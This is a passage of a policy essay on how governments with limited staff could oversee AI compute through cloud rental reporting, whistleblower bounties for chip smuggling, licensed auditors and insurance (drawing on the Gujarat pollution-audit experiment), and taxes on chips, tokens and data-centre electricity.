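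Investigators seem to follow up only a small share of the suspicious activity reports that banks file. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. Banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and the figure leaves out reports that investigators search later without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true if most reports go unread until a name in one of them comes up in another case.

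Small banks spend a larger share of their operating expenses on compliance than large banks do. Of the 11 banks that GAO examined, the three smallest each spent about 2% and the three largest each spent less than 1%. A similar duty on cloud companies would probably favour Amazon and Microsoft over a small competitor.

Heavy penalties haven't made every bank diligent. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after failing to monitor 92% of its transaction volume for six years. Regulators evidently didn't stop this for most of that time, despite the missing reports.

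Cloud reporting could avoid much of the overload if it covered only large rentals. Even if owners rented out all the world's AI compute, about 20 million H100s, in blocks just above the American limit, there would be at most

20,000,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 26,400

such rentals at any one time. That is about 0.6% of the number of bank reports in a year, and the true figure must be much lower, because the largest owners use many chips themselves and some customers rent far more than 758. A size limit also removes most of the reason for defensive reporting. A bank employee has to decide whether a payment looks suspicious, but a cloud company mostly has to compare a rental with a number.

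Some customers will stay just under the limit, as people do when they split cash deposits to avoid a bank report. BIS could ask for a simple list of smaller rentals, perhaps those above 200 chips, and use software to look for customers with the same owner. This would cost more to run and cover more innocent customers, but officials would not need to read most of the entries.

### Paying informers, from medieval England to BIS

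A company's reports are of little use when its managers would rather not know. Between 2007 and 2015, foreign customers moved about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, through accounts at Danske Bank's Estonian branch. Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading unit in the Baltic countries, warned his superiors in 2013. The argument for bounties is that they give people like him a reason to contact the government directly.

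Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, argues that bounties should be most valuable where the state is weakest. Fourteenth-century England had little capacity to enforce its laws, so it let private informers prosecute offenders and keep half the penalty. These cases are called *qui tam* actions, from the Latin for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. Abuses became so common that the practice fell into disrepute. Some informers threatened to prosecute people under obscure laws unless they paid.

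The United States passed its own version, the False Claims Act, in 1863, when Lincoln's government had few prosecutors to pursue suppliers who overcharged the Union Army. Congress revised it in 1986. A whistleblower who finds that a company has defrauded the government must now give the Justice Department the chance to take over the case. If the department takes over and wins, the whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for up to 30%, but a sensible lawyer will hesitate to pursue a case the department has examined and turned down.

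Braithwaite credits whistleblower cases with more than $12 billion in recoveries between 1986 and 2003. The title of the Justice Department statement he cites suggests that this figure covers all False Claims Act cases, including those the government started. In recent years, though, whistleblower cases have brought in most of the money, including more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion recovered in fiscal 2024.

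Braithwaite reasons that if bounties add something even in the United States, which has strong public prosecutors, they should add more elsewhere. This is only partly convincing, because although American prosecutors may leave fewer gaps to fill, the country also has the courts, lawyers and collectable fines that bounties depend on. He accepts that inefficient or corrupt courts might not cope with the cases.

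The U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would bring bounties to export control, but in a weaker form:

| | Medieval England | False Claims Act | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring the case | The informer | The Justice Department, or the whistleblower if it declines | The government only |
| Informer's share | Half the penalty | 15–25%, or up to 30% alone | 10–30% of the fine collected, if Commerce chooses to pay |
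| Main check on abuse | Little at first | Government reviews the case first | Awards only for statements under penalty of perjury |

Commerce would have 120 days after the act became law to open a secure reporting website. It would have to decide within 60 days whether each report was credible, investigate if it was, and update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. People could report anonymously through a lawyer, although Commerce might require their names before paying them. Employers could not punish people for reporting, and an employee dismissed for it could win reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs in an American court.

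Foreign citizens could claim awards too, which makes sense because much of the smuggling happens abroad. But an American court order may not help a warehouse worker in Malaysia much if they have lost their job. The act also generally denies awards to compliance and internal audit staff, who are often the first to see a false customer record. They can qualify in some cases, such as when at least 120 days have passed since they told a senior compliance officer or their supervisor.

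### What a whistleblower might earn

Suppose a salesperson reports that a server distributor has smuggled $50 million worth of chips. BIS imposes a fine of twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum it used against Applied Materials, and collects all of it:

fine = 2 × $50 million = $100 million

award = 10% to 30% of $100 million = $10 million to $30 million

That would make up for a lost career. But if the distributor had already moved its money and paid only $1 million, the award would be $100,000 to $300,000, and two colleagues who reported together would have to split it equally. They might also wait years to be paid, given how slowly the Applied Materials case moved.

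The reward is therefore largest for employees of established companies and smallest where BIS most needs information. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each handled transactions above $100 million, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such networks are unlikely to pay fines on that scale. A tip that led to a seized shipment but no fine would apparently earn nothing, because the award formula counts only fines. The act sets up a fund to hold fines from whistleblower cases, so Congress could allow a minimum payment from it for tips that stop a shipment.

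BIS would also have to cope with the volume of reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets and pays awards of 10–30%, received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. BIS has about 150 investigators, and even a tenth as many tips would make the 60-day deadline hard to meet. The act lets Commerce bar people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, which should help with the worst cases.

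The absence of private lawsuits matters more. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act can go to court if officials do nothing, whereas an export whistleblower could only wait for the next 90-day update. Lau and colleagues, citing *The New York Times*, report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The bill would give BIS more leads, but it would do little about leaders who choose not to pursue them.

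The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the Senate bill's latest status as "held at the desk", which means the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. The bill isn't among the three measures Eastland names in the defence deal either, so it too may lapse in January.

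### Rivals, private clusters and innocent customers

Several large cloud companies also build AI models or have invested in companies that do. Google might learn from a compulsory check that a competitor was starting a large training run, and Microsoft might be slow to report OpenAI, its long-standing partner. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because the duties would apply to few providers and customers. But those few include the companies with the most valuable secrets. A regulator could reduce these risks by collecting only the type and amount of computing, and by asking large customers to file the same figures separately. Even a small office could then compare the two sets of figures and ask about any differences.

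A company that runs its own chips has no independent provider to check it. Heim and colleagues propose giving it the same duties as a cloud company, so that it couldn't avoid them by calling its use "internal". But the regulator would still be relying on the company to report on itself, and employees may be the only independent source. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act wouldn't reward them for exposing a false report about a training run, because it covers only breaches of export law.

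Reporting large compute rentals raises fewer privacy problems than reporting bank accounts. Very few individuals rent as many as 758 H100s, and European data protection law restricts information about companies less than information about people. But companies have trade secrets, and foreign governments may not want American officials to know what they compute. Heim and colleagues warn that reporting duties could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, and that customers could move to countries with looser oversight unless several governments adopted the same rules.

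An employee with a grudge, or a competitor's employee hoping for a reward of several million dollars, might accuse an honest firm. The perjury rule deters deliberate lies but not careless guesses, so BIS should keep accusations confidential until it has checked them. Cloud companies could also make false accusations, but they are more likely to harm customers by being too cautious. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups, such as charities and money-transfer firms, because checking each customer cost more than the bank earned from it. A cloud company might similarly turn away any small firm with Chinese directors, even if the firm's owners and headquarters are in Singapore. The cloud company should at least tell the customer why, and the customer should be able to ask BIS for a ruling. BIS would need staff to rule quickly, since a start-up without computing power may go out of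 business while it waits.

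## The case for licensed private auditors and compulsory insurance

A government without the staff to inspect data centres and read reports could leave most of the checking to private firms and supervise only those firms. Supporters of this approach would require companies to hire a licensed auditor or buy insurance from a firm that loses money when something goes wrong. Private firms would pay the specialists' salaries, and officials would need only enough expertise to tell good auditors from bad ones. Even that may be too much for a weak regulator, because auditors have a strong reason to please the companies that choose and pay them.

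### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) contains the most developed proposal of this kind. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that the scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems at once, a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that legislators and officials struggle to turn a legal duty into a technical requirement quickly. A parliament can ban unjustified discrimination in hiring in one sentence, but somebody then has to decide which tests a hiring model must pass, and on what data. Most governments have left such decisions to standard-setting bodies outside government. This produces the democratic deficit, in which industry engineers end up deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product. Hadfield and Clark think people whom voters can remove should make that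 choice.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions a bank may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome, and each company must hire one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations. For a bank, it might build software that samples transactions automatically. The government audits the private regulators' results and can take away their licences.

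Competition between private regulators is meant to reward cheaper and better methods, but it helps only if the government can spot and remove lenient regulators, because companies may prefer them. That is feasible for bank fraud, where there are thousands of transactions to examine each month. It is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose each of five AI developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. A private regulator responsible for all five would expect about one catastrophe in 20 years, and one that made its clients twice as safe would expect one in 40, so a licensing office could not tell the two regulators apart in time.

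Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

### The audit laws of 2026

American legislators took up parts of this idea in 2026. Their laws and bills cover AI developers, their models and their auditors, but not data centres. The closest they come is requiring developers to protect model weights from theft, which depends partly on the building where the weights are kept.

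California's SB 813, signed on 9 September, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. A company that hires one may benefit in court, where the audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A July version of the bill would have given the agency's job to a new AI safety commission, according to the California State Assembly.

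The other law regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must join a public register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own work, or assign anyone who helped to run the audited system for the client in the previous 12 months. They also may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have made them wait 12 months afterwards, and a bill before the New York State Senate would let officials there impose such a wait. The California agency may investigate complaints about auditors but doesn't have to. It estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

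In July, Illinois went further and became the first state to make audits compulsory. From January 2028, under SB 315, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks and examines its internal controls. The law firm Cooley writes that the developer must give the audit report to two state bodies, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the developer sends them a redacted version and that no state body has an explicit right to see the full one.

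Virginia has only commissioned a study. The act, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether the state should develop a framework for verification organizations. The commission also had to consider what this would cost and, if it favoured the idea, whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme.

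The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, resembles Hadfield and Clark's model most closely. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, a centre in the Commerce Department would license verification organizations, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The verifier would judge whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that audits would occur twice a year. The centre would receive $100 million a year for three years and could pay experts above the normal federal scale, so the sponsors evidently didn't expect private auditors to replace public expertise.

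The sponsors later split the draft into several bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which reserves licensed verifiers for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers would need only an annual compliance audit. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make developers fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

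The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from adding their own audit duties. Trahan proposed in November to preserve state laws that protect the public better, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that no revised bill text had followed.

OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a blog post quoted by CIO Dive, the company said it would prefer a federal requirement. A developer may sincerely want outside scrutiny, but it has less to fear from an auditor it can choose.

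### The Gujarat auditor experiment

The best evidence on private auditors comes from Gujarat, whose pollution regulator also took part in the inspection experiment described earlier. The state had required private pollution audits of many factories since the 1990s. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and reported the results to the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, leaving the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

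- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a common pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit;
- staff from engineering colleges measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants, covering about a fifth of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, audit reports were mostly false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

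Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more honest only at the plants under the new rules, which suggests that the false reports were due more to the incentives than to the individuals. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is a modest reduction relative to the differences between plants, but most of it came from the worst polluters.

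The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one achieved. Researchers organised the repeat measurements. An ordinary agency might let them lapse after a few years, or let auditors find out which plants it will visit. Still, randomised tests of audit systems are rare, and the effect on false reports was very large. Gujarat's regulator went on to adopt random assignment in 2015.

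### Comparing the laws with Gujarat

The experiment supports fairly specific rules. The client should not choose the auditor or control the fee. An independent team should repeat part of the work without warning, and accurate auditors should earn more. The full report must reach an authority that can punish the client, since the plants would otherwise have had little reason to clean up.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Random repeat checks | Who must receive the full report |
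|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new rules | Lottery | Common pool | Yes | Regulator |
| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants one | Company | No | Nobody specified |
| California AB 1405 | Company | Company | No, but the agency may investigate complaints | Company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Company | None that DLA Piper or Cooley mentions | Company; the law firms differ on the state |
| Federal draft | Company, from licensed verifiers | Company | None in the sponsors' summary | Licensing centre |

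Virginia has no audit scheme to compare yet, so it could still adopt all these rules.

None of the other measures takes the choice of auditor away from the company. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a good report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. The plants in Gujarat had the same power under the old system, and it was probably enough to corrupt the reports.

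The federal draft does best on access to reports, and verifiers have some reason to be accurate because they can lose their licences under the FRONTIER Act. But the June draft would also have stopped victims from suing a careless verifier over losses caused by a model it had audited. Holding verifiers to account would then have depended entirely on the licensing centre noticing their mistakes.

Legislators could improve any of these laws without much new bureaucracy. Each developer could pay a fixed audit fee into a state account, and the agency could choose an auditor by lottery from those with the right expertise and no conflict of interest. Developers might reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen firm access to their trade secrets, so legislators might have to let them reject one auditor.

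### What an auditor could check in a data centre

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollution and find the correct figure. A model's catastrophic risk can't be checked that way. Two competent auditors might examine the same model and disagree, and a regulator couldn't easily tell which was wrong. Licensed auditing would therefore suit data centres, which are easier to measure, better than the models that the 2026 laws cover.

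Chip counts are the simplest case. The auditor could draw a random sample from the owner's inventory, just as an inspector would from a register of chips. To find chips the owner left off the inventory, the auditor could compare the site's electricity use with what the listed machines should draw.

Checking customer records takes more judgement. An auditor could repeat the cloud company's own checks on 20 large customers, and might find that two with different names paid from the same bank account. It could also add up the rentals that count towards the American limit. But if the owner has forged a complete set of records, the second team may be deceived by the same documents as the first.

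For physical security, the auditor could test locks and cameras, check who has entered the server rooms, and hire people to try to break in. Many data centres already buy security audits because their customers demand them, so qualified firms exist. The data centre's owner usually chooses and pays these firms.

A small regulator could supervise such audits by repeating some of them. If it repeats a fifth at random, an auditor who files *n* false reports gets caught at least once with probability

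1 − 0.8ⁿ

If the regulator repeats a random fifth of all audits, and a repeat visit always exposes a false report, the chance of catching a dishonest auditor is 20% after one false report, 49% after three and 89% after ten. With 100 data centres audited once a year each, the regulator would need to make 20 repeat visits a year. These should follow within days of the original audit, before the owner has time to move any servers.

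An auditor's expected loss from filing a false report has to exceed the bribe. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million from its licence over the coming years and would lose the licence if caught. If the chance of being caught is 20%, one false report has an expected cost of $2 million. A factory in Gujarat would hardly have offered that much, but somebody hiding $50 million worth of smuggled chips might. The regulator should therefore repeat nearly every audit of the largest sites and fewer of the small ones.

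### Insurance and the nuclear example

Compulsory insurance gives a private inspector its own reason to be strict. An insurer that expects to pay for any accident can charge careless clients more, demand improvements or refuse coverage. The regulator mainly has to check that each company holds a valid policy from an insurer that can pay.

Supporters often point to nuclear power. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and no insurer would cover the whole risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to buy insurance and limits their total liability. Each large plant site now carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, all the country's reactor owners share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. With about 95 reactors, this makes available

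$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion

A surcharge can add a little more, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

The shared layer of nuclear insurance gives every reactor owner a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect and grade reactors, and the grades affect what owners pay for property insurance. But owners had other reasons to cooperate, including the fear that another accident would end nuclear power in the United States. A public regulator with thousands of staff also inspected the plants, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement in safety came from insurance.

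An AI scheme with the same amounts would be much too small. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by property damage above $1 billion, and a $500 million policy would cover only half of that. If the five companies that own most AI compute each added $158 million, the total would still be only $1.3 billion. These companies could afford far larger contributions, but in a pool of five, each would have a great deal of influence over the inspectors.

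Insurers have little reason to pay for expensive inspections if the compulsory cover is small compared with the possible damage. Japanese law required about ¥120 billion of financial cover for the Fukushima Daiichi plant before the 2011 disaster. The operator has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, largely with government support, so the required cover was roughly 1% of that amount.

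### Whether insurers reduce risk

Studies of other industries give mixed results. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, which closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups, leaving owners to buy private insurance. Unlike the state fund, private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years.

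Evidence from car insurance and directors' liability insurance is less encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that American laws requiring drivers to buy insurance led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Baker and Griffith interviewed people who insure company directors against lawsuits, and found that the insurers did little to monitor their clients' behaviour.

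The fuel-tank insurers could learn which precautions worked because there were many similar tanks and leaks were frequent. Insurers could learn about fires, thefts and power failures at data centres in much the same way. But they have almost no past claims to price an AI catastrophe from, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. If a government made insurance against AI catastrophes compulsory anyway, insurers might charge prices that only the largest developers could pay, or fill the policies with exclusions.

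Insurance also does little about smuggling, because there is rarely a victim who can sue when chips are diverted. A bond would work better. The exporter would hire a financial company to guarantee a payment to the government if the chips went missing, and the company would then recover the money from the exporter. At about $30,000 a chip, the average price in the C4ADS records, a full-value bond on 1,000 chips would be $30 million, and a 2% annual fee would cost an honest exporter $600,000 a year. With $30 million at stake, the financial company would look closely at the buyer before signing, and would probably refuse a shell company with no assets.

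### When the regulator can't supervise the auditors

Supervising auditors can be a large job. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, well above that of BIS. In its 2024 inspections, the board still found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in 39% of the audits it reviewed. It looks for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. Fewer audits would be needed for data centres, since there are far fewer of them to audit than listed companies, but the supervisor would still need people who could recognise a bad audit.

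A weak regulator can reduce the number of decisions it has to make. It could assign auditors by public lottery and publish their fee in advance, which would leave officials few favours to sell. It could also ask an outside institution to repeat the audits, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A country without enough chip specialists might use a foreign university.

Hadfield and Clark's idea of mutual recognition would let a country with a weak regulator accept auditors that a stronger state had already licensed, without judging their qualifications itself. But the stronger state would have little reason to check the auditors' work abroad, and they could be less careful there than in the state that licensed them. The weaker country would still need repeat checks of its own.

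A shortage of auditors would undermine most of these safeguards. If only two firms qualify, a lottery changes little, and revoking one firm's licence would give the other a monopoly. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter by the commentator amuse on X, warns that a long wait for one of a few qualified firms could keep new developers out of the market. It notes that the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office review the supply of verifiers every year. A country that can't attract several independent auditors would probably do better with a few public inspectors.

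Private auditors can't punish firms. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, so owners had reason to worry about an honest report. Where courts are too slow to punish anyone, an honest report may change nothing. Compulsory insurance fails for a similar reason. If victims can't win their cases, insurers pay no claims and have no reason to inspect firms.

A cash deposit would partly avoid the courts. The data centre's owner would pay it before opening and lose it if two separate teams found chips missing. The owner could still sue, but the delay would hurt the owner instead of the government. Corrupt officials might invent missing chips to seize deposits, so an outside body should hold the money and release it only when both teams' counts agree.

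## The case for taxing chips, computing and electricity

A government can collect a tax without deciding whether a firm has broken a rule. Officials find out how many chips a company bought or how much electricity it used, multiply that by a rate and send a bill. An existing tax office could do much of this work, and the money could pay for the specialists needed to run other policy instruments.

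Faivre and Cen (2026) make this case at length in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Firms already file tax returns and employ accountants. Tax offices already assess, audit and penalise firms, and can check a new return against their existing records. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax laws through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes if opponents try to block them.

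Faivre and Cen want part of the revenue to pay for oversight. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the federal standards agency at least $55 million for AI research, with no more than $10 million for its centre on AI standards. A tax on the industry could provide a steadier income, much as fees on tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. But the regulator gets the money only if the law reserves it for oversight, and even then a legislature could cut the agency's ordinary budget by the same amount.

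The paper presents taxes as an addition to other rules. Companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before, and they have the money to lobby for exemptions. The paper acknowledges comments from the office of Elizabeth Warren, a senator who has called for an AI tax.

### Four things a government could tax

Whether a tax office can manage without AI experts depends on the tax base, which is the thing the government measures and charges for.

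| Tax base | Who has the figures | Easiest way to avoid the tax | Harm it tracks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Sellers and customs officers | Declare a low price, or smuggle | Growth in computing power generally |
| Computing operations | Nobody reliably, though cloud companies record hours of use | Understate use on privately owned machines | Risks from training very large models |
| Tokens | AI companies | Run a freely available model in-house | Replacement of human work |
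| Data-centre electricity | Electricity suppliers | Build in another state or country | Strain on the local grid |

Chips are a suitable target for a national tax because few companies sell them. If the tax is a percentage of the price, though, a seller could charge less for the chip and more for the software that comes with it. Google uses many of its chips in its own data centres, so those chips never have a sale price. A fixed charge per unit of total processing performance (TPP) would solve both problems because it wouldn't depend on the price.

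The number of computing operations is a better guide to the size of a training run, but a secure meter for counting them is unlikely to be in wide use before 2032. Faivre and Cen consider taxing purchases of computing time instead. Large firms could avoid this tax by building their own data centres, so it would have to cover internal use too. Because internal use has no price, the government would need to charge by the hour or by some other unit.

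### The argument over tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and produces. AI companies already bill many customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage tax to that bill. At a 10% rate, the company would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The tax would apply only to final consumption, and small AI companies would be exempt.

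The best argument for taxing tokens is that the revenue would go to the country where the customer is. A country with no data centres or AI companies of its own can't raise anything from a tax on data-centre electricity, however much AI its people use.

Checking the number of tokens is difficult. Only the AI company sees the whole process that produces an answer, including "reasoning" tokens that it may hide from the customer, so it could report too few. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company check the count in three stages:

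1. It tries to verify the number from its own records and the model's outputs.
2. If that fails, it charges an average amount for that type of model, as Norway has done with oil companies.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show an outside auditor how the model generated its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would require the third stage, which a government without specialists could hardly supervise. A company could also avoid the tax by downloading a free model and running it on its own machines, where no cloud company would count the tokens. To close this gap, Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international register of chips and on monitoring built into the hardware.

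Irwin and colleagues defend a tax on tokens against people who would prefer a tax on operations. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If engineers make the model twice as efficient, it produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations. A tax on operations would then fall by half, even though the model replaces just as much human work, while a tax on tokens would stay the same.

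This reply is reasonable if the tax is meant to replace lost taxes on wages, but weak if it is meant to limit electricity use, which would probably fall along with the operations. The example also assumes a fixed charge per token, but the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall by half if the company passed on its savings by halving its price. They accept that operations may be easier to audit, and would welcome a combination of the two taxes. Neither would be complete alone, since a token tax misses the training of new models.

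### What a 5% levy on chips would raise

Suppose a government charges 5% on 100,000 chips that sell for $30,000 each:

100,000 × $30,000 × 0.05 = $150 million

That is nearly two-thirds of BIS's budget for 2026. The levy comes to $1,500 a chip. A charge of about 9.5 cents per unit of TPP would raise the same amount from an H100, which has a TPP of 15,832.

A levy of 0.1% on Nvidia's revenue, which was about $216 billion in fiscal 2026, would pay for the whole increase that BIS has requested for 2027. A levy that small would have almost no effect on how many chips people buy. That is an advantage if a government mainly wants to pay for inspectors, because companies would have less reason to fight the levy or move abroad to escape it.

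### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia has more large data centres than any other American state. Since 1 July 2026 it has charged their operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). The electricity supplier adds the tax to the monthly bill, and the account holder is liable. Operators that generate their own power must also report and pay, so they cannot avoid the tax by doing without a supplier. The tax expires after two years.

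The state borrowed the rules on audits, penalties and appeals from an existing part of its tax code, and collection began in September. This supports Faivre and Cen's claim that a government can set up such a tax quickly. But the state had received only $25 million by mid-October, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026). Officials expected $90 million or more for the first two months once utilities with older payment systems had paid in full.

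Virginia hopes to raise $600 million a year, which would take about 54.5 terawatt-hours of electricity:

$600 million ÷ $0.011 = 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours

Harvard researchers estimated that Virginia's 142 largest data centres used 21.4 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025 (WVTF, *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use*, 2026). At that level the tax would raise only $235 million a year, but revenue of $90 million in two months implies annual use of about 49 terawatt-hours. Smaller sites and rapid growth probably explain much of the difference. Virginia can bill from meter readings without resolving it.

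The tax is too low to change much about how companies use AI chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. If it runs all year, the tax on each chip is

1.275 × 8,760 hours × $0.011 ≈ $123

or about 0.4% of a $30,000 purchase price. Savings across a whole building matter more. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, calculates that an operator who permanently cuts its load by one megawatt would owe about $96,000 less each year.

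Virginia also refunds operators anything it collects above $600 million a year, in proportion to what each paid. Once the total reaches that level, the industry as a whole pays nothing extra for using more power. Greenberg Traurig infers that legislators wanted to balance the budget, not to discourage new data centres.

Virginia still exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026), more than three times what the electricity tax can raise for the general budget. A legislative review covered in Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) estimated that each dollar companies saved through the exemption between fiscal 2021 and 2025 generated 22 cents in state tax. The estimate excludes local property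 taxes, which can be large. Repealing the exemption would not have required a new tax, but the industry had long protected it by threatening to build elsewhere, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*.

Virginia plans to spend the first $600 million a year on education and health care, including cheaper health insurance for about 200,000 people, and has set none of it aside for a regulator. Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give the state a stake in having more data centres built. A future governor who wanted to refuse permits might have to explain why insurance would cost more.

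### The government's share of chip sales to China

The United States has created a much more direct conflict of interest. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief said the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia eventually reported only about $60 million in revenue from its H20 chip under those licences (IBTimes UK, *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift*, 2026). The government's share would have been about $9 million.

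For the more powerful H200, the share rose to 25%. Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50% and he had countered with 15% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The rate therefore came from bargaining with the company, and apparently not from any estimate of the harm the chips might do.

American law forbids the government to tax exports or export licences. World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* describes how an import tariff avoids this ban. Nvidia brings chips made in Asia into the United States, pays the 25% tariff and then sends them on to China. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It exempts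 chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods.

This makes the government a partner in sales it is supposed to control. If an H200 sells for $30,000 and the tariff applies to that price, the Treasury gains $7,500 when BIS approves the sale and nothing when it refuses. The proceeds could easily exceed the regulator's own budget. A quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in Chinese sales for the three months to October 2026 is $600 million, more than twice what BIS has to spend in a year. (The sum is an upper estimate, because the sales figure may include chips other than the H200.)

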